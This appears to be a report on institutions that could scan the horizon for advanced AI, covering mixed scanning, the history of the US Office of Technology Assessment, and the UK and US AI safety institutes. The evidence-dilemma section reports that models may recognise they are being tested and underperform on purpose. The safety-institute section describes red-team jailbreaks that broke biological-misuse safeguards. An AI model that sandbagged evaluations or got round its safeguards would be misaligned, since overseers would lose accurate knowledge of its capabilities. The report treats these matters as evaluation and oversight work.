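# Institutions That Could Scan the Horizon for Advanced AI

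## What is broad horizon scanning, and what would it have to cover for advanced AI?

Horizon scanning is a regular, wide search for early signs of change that may matter to decisions, begun before anyone has asked about a particular issue. Governments use it to learn of threats and opportunities while there is still time to prepare. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes it as the systematic collection of insights on emerging trends and "weak signals", faint hints of change that has not yet become a trend. The practice is common. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* reviews 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, some run by single government units and others by international groups.

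Governments have a strong reason to scan for developments in advanced AI, but doing so is hard. They would have to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products and agents that companies build on them. An AI agent is a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), yet only a handful of firms train frontier models, and much of what they know is not public. A government that has to decide on testing rules or a treaty needs someone to watch the whole field and identify early which developments deserve close study. Five candidates for that work are the former US Office of Technology Assessment, national AI safety institutes, the International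 AI Safety Report, the UN scientific panel on AI, and government foresight units.

### Horizon scanning and its neighbours

A scanner's job is to tell ministers about developments they have not heard of, usually in a short note that gives a reason to look further. This differs from answering a minister's request for a paper on a known subject, such as deepfakes. In July 2026, the United Nations panel recorded that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded the developers' own risk thresholds. A scanner would have reported the first such case when it happened, before anyone knew whether it would become regular practice.

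Horizon scanners can choose how far ahead to look. Sir Jon Day's 2013 review of horizon scanning in the UK government defined it as looking beyond the current parliamentary term, and the Government Office for Science keeps his definition in *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025). That timescale suits pensions better than AI, where change can be much faster. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users in two months, so anyone scanning AI has to think about the next quarter as well as the next decade.

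Model testers give a single system tasks and record what it can do, often before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The companies could test for this risk only because someone had already thought of it.

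Forecasters estimate a number or a date to answer a question that someone has already stated. The Government Office for Science notes that most forecasting models extend past trends and assume that the way the system works won't change, so they become less reliable over longer periods. The United Nations panel extended one such trend in its report. A study had found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can finish was doubling every four to seven months. The panel reasoned that, if the rate held, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

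Technology assessment is a detailed study, usually requested by a legislature, of one technology's likely effects and the policy options. For example, AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India. The panel linked the benefit to an existing care network that ensured patients got follow-up treatment. A parliament thinking of buying such a system would want an assessment to cover what it costs, who is responsible for a missed case, and what happens in a district with no such network.

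Strategic foresight is structured work on several possible futures, often through scenarios, to test present policy. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, developed by the OECD, that range from stagnation to accelerating improvement. Officials can test a draft law against each scenario to find where it would fail. Horizon scanning provides information for this work, and the European Environment Agency lists it among the tools of foresight. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, argues that a strategy needs further steps, in which people define a target and work back from it to the present. Scenario workshops also need scanning, because without it participants will mostly rearrange what they already know.

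### Etzioni's two cameras

No office has the staff to look closely at everything, so scanners need a rule for dividing their attention. The American sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed one in his 1967 paper *Mixed-Scanning: A "Third" Approach to Decision-Making*, which argued against two schools. Rationalists held that a decision-maker should set goals, survey every option and its consequences, and pick the best. Incrementalists, including the political scientist Charles Lindblom, replied that nobody does or could work that way, and that officials do better to compare a few options close to existing policy and adjust as they go. *Planning in Dutch cultural policy* (Blokland 1993) summarizes the incrementalists' argument that people disagree about goals, that society is too complex and knowledge too thin for sweeping decisions, and that small steps leave less room for error and are easier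 to correct.

Etzioni illustrated mixed scanning with a worldwide weather observation system that uses satellites. A rationalist would photograph the entire sky in fine detail as often as possible, and would be overwhelmed by pictures that cost too much to analyse. An incrementalist would point the cameras at regions where trouble had recently developed, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and would miss a storm that built up somewhere new. Etzioni proposed using two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the whole sky without much detail and a second that zooms in on places where the first shows something that needs a closer look. He granted that this approach could miss trouble that only a detailed camera would reveal, but thought it less likely than incrementalism to miss obvious trouble in unfamiliar places.

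Broad horizon scanning has to include unfamiliar areas, because looking closely only where trouble has appeared before just adds detail about those places. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks or biology, for example, are detailed and worth having, but even careful testing could miss a change in how companies use AI in their own research.

Etzioni tied this to a distinction between fundamental and incremental decisions. In a fundamental decision, the decision-maker sets a direction by exploring the main alternatives in light of the goals, leaving out detail to keep an overview. Incremental decisions fill in the detail within that direction. Incrementalists held that fundamental decisions are rare, and they could point to public budgets that moved only a little from year to year. Etzioni replied that the small decisions get their meaning from the large ones. The American defence budget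 rose from about 5 percent of national output to about 10 percent when the Korean War began, then stayed near that level for years. An analyst who compared each later year with the one before would have found modest changes, all of which followed from the decision to fight.

Revising a testing manual for AI models is an incremental decision, while choosing whether to license the training of frontier models is a fundamental one. A government that only revises manuals still makes the fundamental choice by default. Small steps can also be hard to undo, and Blokland criticizes supporters of incrementalism for wrongly assuming that such steps have limited consequences. The release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, is a good example because it can look like one more product launch. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights afterwards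 and that the safeguards are easier to remove.

The satellite comparison overstates how much a horizon scanner can see. A storm is visible from orbit, but much of AI development is hidden because developers keep test results and plans private. A broad scan that relies on public sources will therefore miss some important developments.

Blokland's own case shows another weakness. In 1992 the Dutch government tried something like mixed scanning for the arts. The minister of culture set out broad aims, and an advisory council judged 316 grant applications within them. After the council published its 1,040-page advice, the institutions whose grants were in danger dominated public discussion. The exercise also needed a debate about the aims of cultural policy, but that debate had to compete with them for attention. Etzioni saw the division of effort between the wide look and the close look as a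 strategic choice, to be revised as the situation changes. The Dutch experience suggests that somebody also has to defend the wide look, since people with money at stake will rarely do it.

### The evidence dilemma

Broad scanning matters more when firm evidence arrives late. General-purpose AI changes quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

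The United Nations panel uses the same term and emphasizes the risk of waiting. It writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. The United Nations (2026) repeated the point in its 1 July press release, calling it an "evidence challenge". Neither version mentions the risk of acting too early. A reader of the panel could conclude that delay is the only mistake, whereas Bengio and colleagues give a reason to prefer measures that a government can reverse.

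The panel is more useful on why the evidence lags. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. Some tests have become so easy that leading models score almost perfectly. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and could do worse on purpose when the test concerns a dangerous capability. Agents are also hard to test because they work for long stretches without supervision, and researchers have few good methods for assessing that. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel still judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to testing in live environments, inspecting the inside of a model, and tracking systems after release.

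Horizon scanning helps with timing because a scanner who spots a faint sign can get a study started before a decision is due. Officials then have an alternative to acting without evidence or waiting. Scanning also produces false alarms. The OECD lists interpreting early signals among the challenges of the practice, and an office that raises the alarm every month will soon lose its readers. Etzioni's scheme limits the harm from false alarms because a signal prompts only a closer look, which takes much less effort than making a law.

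### Six fields to watch

*Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, from the UK's Government Analysis Function, recommends the PESTLE list, which civil service analysts often use to divide a scan into political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental change. The technological heading is too coarse for advanced AI because it covers both models on sale, which anyone can try, and the work that produced them, which only insiders can watch. A different checklist, also with six headings, fits the subject better.

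- Model capabilities. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, as the United Nations panel reports. Scanners also have to watch the tests themselves, since a test that every leading model passes can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one.
- What developers do internally, including AI-assisted research. AI already helps to develop AI, the panel notes, and Bengio and colleagues name the speeding-up of AI research by AI as a way in which progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. Developers have the best view of this field and commercial reasons to keep it private.
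- Companies, chips and money. One firm holds 80 percent or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the finest chips, TSMC in making those chips, Nvidia in designing AI chips. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15 percent. Companies have to order chips and build data centres before they can train a larger model, so this is a good place to look for early signs.
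- Use and harm in society. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, researchers found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 percent. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A scanner with only one of the two countries in view would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.
- Military and security uses. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their report has eight sections on particular risks, and none of the eight takes as its subject what armed forces do with AI, which is a reason to give the matter a heading of its own.
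- Law and international politics. The panel found countries passing AI laws that contradict one another, and it cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It also warns of the coercive power that a state gains when it can withdraw computing support from another.

Environmental effects have no separate heading. The power demand of data centres is covered under chips and money, and damage to people's surroundings is covered under harm in society.

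The practical reason for watching all six fields is that changes in one affect the others. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, outside testers no longer see the most advanced capabilities, and governments with no large developer at home have to bargain for access. An office that followed only published test results would notice little change.

The Government Office for Science names missed changes, the result of scanning too narrowly, as the first thing to watch out for. Broad horizon scanning has to cover all six fields, so an institution that studies only two of them, however well, is doing a different kind of valuable work. Independence, expertise and speed are qualities of the institution doing the scanning, and it could have all three while leaving most of the fields unwatched.

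### Independence, expertise and speed

Independence is freedom from pressure by governments, AI companies, funders and other scanners. It depends on appointments, money, access and the right to publish, and a reader with the founding documents and the accounts can check it by asking:

- Who appoints the people who decide on the content, and who can remove them?
- Who pays, and how easily can the payer stop?
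- Can the body publish a finding over the objection of a government or company on which it relies?

A declaration of independence can answer the question about publishing, but it leaves the question about money open. Members of the United Nations panel serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content of their report. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was written with the same discretion. The definition should also cover independence from other scanners, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel too. Two bodies that share a leader and draw on the same research can repeat each other's mistakes while appearing to confirm each other.

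Expertise is the staff's technical and policy knowledge, together with access to information that is not public. Both halves are scarce. The panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change, and a brilliant team that can read only what companies publish will see what everyone else sees. The questions are these:

- In which of the six fields do the staff or members have a professional record?
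- Does a law or a signed agreement give the body access to unreleased models or internal data, and on what terms?
- Has the body published findings that an outsider could not have made?

Speed is the time from an event to its detection, from detection to publication, and from publication to a decision-maker's desk. Dates settle most of it:

- How long after an event does the body first mention it in a document?
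- What is the cut-off date for evidence, and how long after that does the publication come out?
- Does any rule oblige a named official to receive the findings or reply to them?

Any one of the intervals can be long while the others are short. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that appeared in February 2026, so even their newest material was about two months old. The previous edition dated from January 2025. The UN panel came out of a 2025 General Assembly resolution, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. Its last interval was short because the United Nations scheduled the presentation to governments for a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after publication.

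## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment offer, and why did it close?

The Office of Technology Assessment was a small agency that Congress created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies and stopped funding in 1995. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), quotes the law defining the agency's basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which is close to horizon scanning. In practice the staff spent most of their time on long studies requested by congressional committees, and the one director who tried to change this served little more than a year.

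### Why Congress wanted the office

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, proposed technology assessment in 1966. He wanted Congress to learn early about technology's side effects, especially environmental damage. Many of his colleagues cared more about the president's advantage over Congress in expertise. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

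Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the wish for advice independent of the president mattered most in the office's creation. Critics in industry had mocked Daddario's idea as "technology harassment", so its supporters talked less about managing technology and more about informing Congress. In the House debate of February 1972, Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would control seven of the eleven votes on the proposed governing board. The House replaced it with a board made up entirely of members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Members voted for an office they would control, which supports Kunkle's reading. Daddario became its first director but had little freedom to build the early-warning service he had imagined.

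### How a study worked

After negotiations with the Senate, the board had six senators and six representatives, each group split equally between the two parties. It hired the director for up to six years, could dismiss the director sooner, and decided which studies went ahead. A committee chair could request a study, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had no right to request one.

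After the board approved a study, a project leader and one or two colleagues defined the questions, recruited an advisory panel of 15 to 25 outside experts, hired consultants and contractors, and wrote the report. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1978* (1979), the director complained that about 65 professionals were too few for all the current projects. More than 600 outside panel members helped the staff.

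The reports set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any of them. A 1978 study of pipelines that carry crushed coal in water is typical. The staff found that either a pipeline or a railway could be cheaper, depending on the route. Pipeline companies would struggle to compete without a legal power to take land, but granting it could give them a large advantage, because regulators restricted the long-term contracts that railways could offer. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that opposing sides in floor debates often quoted the same study, which supporters took as a sign that the office was doing its job.

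Congress and the public received finished reports at the same time, according to the magazine The Scientist. The law made exceptions for national security and for material that the board withheld under Freedom of Information Act exemptions. From 1978 the staff also wrote a one-page digest of each report, which a member of Congress could read in two or three minutes.

The office's budget grew from $2 million in the 1974 financial year to $21.3 million in 1995, although adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. Congress capped the number of employees for most of the office's life, and from 1985 the cap was 143. The office produced about 750 publications, which included background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment generally took 18 months or longer.

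Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, credit the office's studies with saving $368 million through a review of the Social Security Administration's computer plans, and at least $60 billion through warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government venture to make substitutes for oil. Other people also influenced those decisions, and Graves and Schuman concede that nobody could calculate the office's full effect. But even a small share of those savings would have paid for the office many times over.

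### An attempt to scan the horizon

Board members took control of the agenda early. In February 1974 the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs to help his subcommittee settle a dispute between manufacturers and government experts. The plan had been to consult the office's advisory council, made up mostly of scientists and other eminent outsiders, before choosing any topic. The council would not meet for another month, so the board went ahead without it. Kunkle attributes the 1975 resignation of the council's chairman, Harold Brown, to this kind of treatment.

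Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, became director in January 1978. He reported that nearly all earlier studies had answered requests from senior committee members, and he wanted to do more of the early warning that the law called for. Between February and May his staff asked some 5,000 people to name the three technological issues they considered most important. The staff received more than 1,400 suggestions and added over 2,800 topics from published material, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Develops Priority List to Guide Assessment Activity* (1978). That made 4,293 topics in all.

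Staff merged and ranked the topics using 25 questions, such as how many people a technology would affect and whether a study would provide foresight. By July they had 286 candidates. Peterson and his senior staff reduced these to 50 and then to 37, and commissioned or wrote a ten-page background paper on each of the 37. Peterson interviewed every member of the board, sent drafts to the advisory council and consulted the staff of congressional committees. The final list for 1979 had 30 entries. Water supply came first, "Impact of Microprocessing on Society" ninth and the future of military equipment twelfth. None of the titles mentioned artificial intelligence.

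The exercise was close to Etzioni's mixed scanning. In October 1978 the board approved six studies from the preliminary list, including ones on nuclear war, telecommunications and applied genetics.

As a search for early signs of change, though, the exercise had a serious flaw. One of its five most important questions was whether Congress was already interested, which counts against developments Congress has not yet noticed, the ones a scanner most needs to report. Many of the subjects chosen were large and familiar, such as food, population and housing, and an early sign from one laboratory or product would have had little chance against them. The plan was to revise the list once a year, which is slow for tracking anything that changes quickly.

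Kennedy called the list "the most important work OTA has done to date". Peterson nevertheless resigned in March 1979. Kunkle writes that he resigned because the board disliked his bid for autonomy, and that the bid nearly ended the office. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1979* (1980), the board's vice-chairman, Senator Ted Stevens, described a "tumultuous" year with a budget crisis and other internal problems, but did not mention the list. The priorities exercise was therefore probably one of several causes of the trouble.

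Peterson's successor, the physicist John Gibbons, instead introduced an annual survey of what committees needed and presented the office as a dependable source of advice on request. The next director, Roger Herdman, said in an interview for The Scientist's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* that the office was not "a blue-sky think tank" and was in no position to look 10 or 20 years ahead. The office still did some forward-looking work. The Congressional Research Service mentions "technology scanning products" on possible paths for science and technology, for which the office relied heavily on contractors. But no director after Peterson made a regular search of the whole field central to the office's work.

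### What the office wrote about AI

The office began studying artificial intelligence in the 1980s through its work on factories and research budgets. In 1981 it held a public workshop on robotics, which led to a background paper and eventually to a full assessment, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). The assessment covered programmable machines in manufacturing and their effects on employment, education and the workplace. This is the best example of the office using an inexpensive preliminary study to decide whether to do a full assessment.

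House committees then asked about the state of American research in computing and communications. The Office of Technology Assessment responded with *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a report of more than 300 pages. Its four case studies covered artificial intelligence, advanced computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. The chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* explains that these were chosen to show the range of the field. The report also compared foreign programmes, including Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort to build a new kind of computer.

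In 1985 the office was thus studying AI mainly as a branch of research in which the United States might move ahead of other countries or fall behind them. It asked about skilled workers, research institutions, military funding and international competition, which overlap with several of the six fields a modern scan would have to cover. But the committees that requested the study set its questions, and a committee was unlikely to request a study of a danger it had not thought of.

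### The charges against it

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the federal government. Their leaders announced that they would abolish the office. The new majority took up complaints that the office's critics had been making for years.

The best-supported complaint was that studies came too late. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, said that the office had often published its studies after lawmakers had written the relevant legislation. Herdman admitted to Leary that this sometimes happened, but said that his staff issued interim reports and testified about unfinished work when committees asked them to. Gibbons had tried to address the problem as early as 1979 by introducing the "technical memorandum", which let staff publish part of a study before the rest was ready.

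The charge that the office duplicated other agencies' work was weaker. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House spending bill, argued that the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes, and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. The office's defenders answered that the auditors looked mainly at existing programmes and that the research service specialised in quick answers. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that these agencies also faced budget cuts or extra duties and would find the work extremely difficult to take on. The auditors' later record supports him, since they published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

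The accusation of bias began with a dispute over missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles that opponents nicknamed "Star Wars". The office published a sceptical study the next year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused staff of setting out to discredit the plan, and experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but the foundation described the analysts as unsympathetic to missile defence. The administration also alleged that the study had exposed defence secrets, but Kunkle says this charge did not hold up.

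One disputed study is weak evidence of general bias, and the same Heritage paper praised the office's independence and quality controls. But the dispute did lasting damage. Kunkle writes that the office largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards, and this caution made it look more like the Congressional Research Service, which strengthened the charge of duplication. Taking bolder positions, however, would have confirmed the suspicion of bias.

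Neutrality also lost the office supporters. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Only committee leaders and the board could request studies, which protected the staff from too much work but meant that most members of Congress never dealt with them. Many of the Republicans who arrived in 1995 had no idea what the office did.

The office cost about $22 million a year, too little for the saving to explain its closure. Graves and Schuman think symbolism was by far the main reason. They quote Heritage, which argued at the time that the office did good work but that killing it "will make the job of eliminating other government functions far easier". Graves and Schuman both worked for groups that wanted Congress to have more expertise, so they had a reason to play down the other complaints. But Packard praised the office's "invaluable service" even while arguing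 for its abolition, which supports their view that poor performance was not the main issue.

The vote crossed party lines. Republican senators such as Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens defended the office, while the Democrat Harry Reid was a strong critic. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million a year and about three-quarters of the staff. Senators on the appropriations committee feared that a merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed. Kennedy wrote in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that the defenders had won on the merits and "lost narrowly on the politics". The office closed at the end of September 1995. Staff rushed out 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year, but had to abandon a study of how to protect against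 terrorists and small states with weapons of mass destruction.

### Successors in Congress and abroad

Congress returned to technology assessment in 2001, six years after OTA closed, when it told the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, to spend up to $500,000 on a trial. GAO chose to study fingerprint, face and similar recognition systems for border control and published the result in November 2002. In 2019 it set up a dedicated Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with plans to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

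Critics doubted that auditors were the right people for this work. A *Washington Post* editorial in 2018 argued that the agency's culture centred on audits and investigations and that it lacked a large permanent staff of experts whom legislators could get to know. The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted that the agency's reports contained few policy options. But technology assessment was a small part of a much larger organisation, so a hostile majority could not remove it as easily as an earlier one had removed the OTA.

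Congress also commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies how government works, to review the scientific advice Congress receives. The academy reported in October 2019 that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, while the need for technical expertise had grown. It distinguished technology assessments from horizon scans, which it described as reports of 20 to 60 pages on issues that might arise and roughly when. It found that no agency expressly took responsibility for preparing such scans for Congress, though GAO had made some efforts.

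The academy proposed that GAO write more assessments, that the Congressional Research Service give more quick advice, and that a new Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor do the horizon scanning. This division makes sense because the office that closed in 1995 had repeatedly neglected scanning in favour of requested studies. But the proposal was vague on the point that had troubled Peterson. The Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, the groups for which Graves and Schuman worked, asked how the adviser would choose topics and whether the new office was the right place for scanning.

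Meanwhile, legislatures elsewhere had copied the American model. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) reported that Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had adopted or adapted it. Several European parliamentary offices went further by asking groups of ordinary citizens to study a technology and give an informed opinion. A Wilson Center report recommended this method for any new American office, arguing that the old one had never found a good way to include laypeople's views. Former staff disputed this criticism, and Houghton noted that nearly 15,000 people took part in one study of offshore energy. For AI, citizens' panels could help to uncover harms that engineers do not experience, but they take time to organise and would suit an assessment better than a fast scan.

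### Proposals to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive the office mainly by funding it. One precedent is the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory agency that lost its funding in the same year as the office and reopened in 2009 with $1.5 million. The strongest push to revive the technology office came in 2019, when a House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended its return and members of both parties introduced a bill to update it and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. The House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.

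Arguments for reviving the office now often rest on AI. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with former assistant director Peter Blair, mentions observers who want the office back to advise Congress on generative AI, gene editing and quantum computing. Its subtitle compares such an office to a house inspector. The comparison suits technology assessment well, but a buyer calls an inspector after choosing a house, and Congress would still need someone to identify technologies that nobody had thought to assess.

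A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center described Congress as one of the most advised bodies in the world and argued that its central problem was the gap between the information it receives and the information it can absorb. The report still recommended a new support body, along with more technical staff in members' offices and on committees. The argument applies strongly to a horizon-scanning institution, because no one has asked for its warnings or is waiting to read them.

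### How well would it have watched AI?

The office could study almost any of the six fields that a scan of advanced AI needs. Its staff ranged from physicians to physicists, and it handled hundreds of security clearances, so it could study even military subjects. Its main weakness as a scanner was coverage, because its agenda depended on what committees wanted to know. It would probably have written an excellent study of AI and employment, but it might have missed a change inside a laboratory if no committee had heard about it.

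The Office of Technology Assessment was independent of the president and of industry. Its missile defence study stayed in print despite the administration's objections, which is good evidence that the staff could publish unwelcome findings. Its board was divided equally between the parties, so neither could set the agenda alone. None of this protected its budget, which Congress decided every year, and a new majority ended its funding.

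The office had a strong record on expertise. The law also gave it powers that most research bodies lack. Executive agencies had to supply the information it requested, and a majority of its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. A revived office could in principle use the subpoena power to obtain an AI developer's internal test results. The same law prohibits it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to rely on others to test the models.

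Slowness is the hardest of the office's weaknesses to fix. A study of AI that took as long as the office's full studies did could describe models that developers had already replaced, and requests for studies could also come late. Walker said in December 1994 that to survive, the office would have to do more short-term work and fit the annual spending cycle. Kunkle objected that long studies were the last thing distinguishing it from the Congressional Research Service. An office that did only quick studies would have lost the depth that made its reports valuable.

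## How far can national AI safety institutes see beyond the models they test?

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The leading examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing is the institutes' main work, whereas the law barred the Office of Technology Assessment from running laboratories. Companies sometimes let the institutes examine a model before its release, so they can learn things about it that outsiders cannot. They know much less about how companies use AI in their own research, how it affects jobs, or how armed forces use it.

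### The British and American institutes

The UK institute (UK AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. No act of Parliament protects it, so ministers can change its priorities or close it. It has no power to regulate developers.

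The institute grew quickly. By the spring of 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco, and it had published the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Beaumont, who became director in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. His own account of his first months, *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), describes a staff of experts from around the world with direct experience of frontier AI.

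The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes its mandate.

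The latest name fits President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the old term.

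Under its mandate, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, mainly of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, so its work goes somewhat beyond testing. But it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. That priority gives the centre a reason to keep quiet about bad news that might slow adoption.

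Transformer, a publication about AI, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The UK institute has almost six times as much money, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

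No law sets out the centre's duties. In the summer of 2026 a House committee was considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. A statute would protect the centre only in part, since the Office of Technology Assessment had its own act and still lost its budget. But it would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rewrite the centre's purpose, as Lutnick did in 2025.

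### How a testing agreement yields information

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, so they rely on voluntary agreements to learn about unreleased models. The US institute signed its first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

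The company then gives the testers access. The UK institute usually queries the model over the internet through an interface the company controls. Sometimes it gets an unreleased version or one with different safeguards. Companies often reduce the safeguards for tests by the US centre. Testers need to know both whether a model refuses questions about dangerous pathogens and what it would say if it didn't.

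Even when a company is willing to give access, the UK institute often cannot fine-tune its model (train it further on chosen examples). A criminal who obtained the model's weights could do this, so the institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do for malicious users.

The tests range from automatically marked questions to trials with people. In some, a model acts as an agent and tries to break into a mock computer network. In others, specialists look for a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards so that it answers requests it should refuse. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who use it with those who have only the internet.

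In 2024 and 2025, the UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Its specialists broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including systems that monitor conversations as they happen. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

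The testers report weaknesses to the company, which can fix them before or after release. The public learns much less. When the UK institute published the two results, it called the systems Model A and Model B. A company can choose to disclose more in its system card, the testing document it publishes with a new model. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US centre found.

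Secrecy keeps the details of a working jailbreak from people who would use it. Companies might also share less if they expected the press to report every weakness. But a minister in another country or a legislator at home can't tell which company has poor safeguards when the published report only says "Model B". For someone scanning the horizon, the private report to the developer would be far more useful than the published one.

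Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them. In 2026 the institutes named the open-weight models they tested and published results quickly. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days later. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

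The two institutes were faster still with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the release of the weights as still to come, so the assessment probably took no more than eleven days.

The UK institute has also used such tests to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. It gave leading models 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months, according to UK AISI. The US centre likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. This agreement is reassuring,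 but the two institutes share research, so their results are not fully independent.

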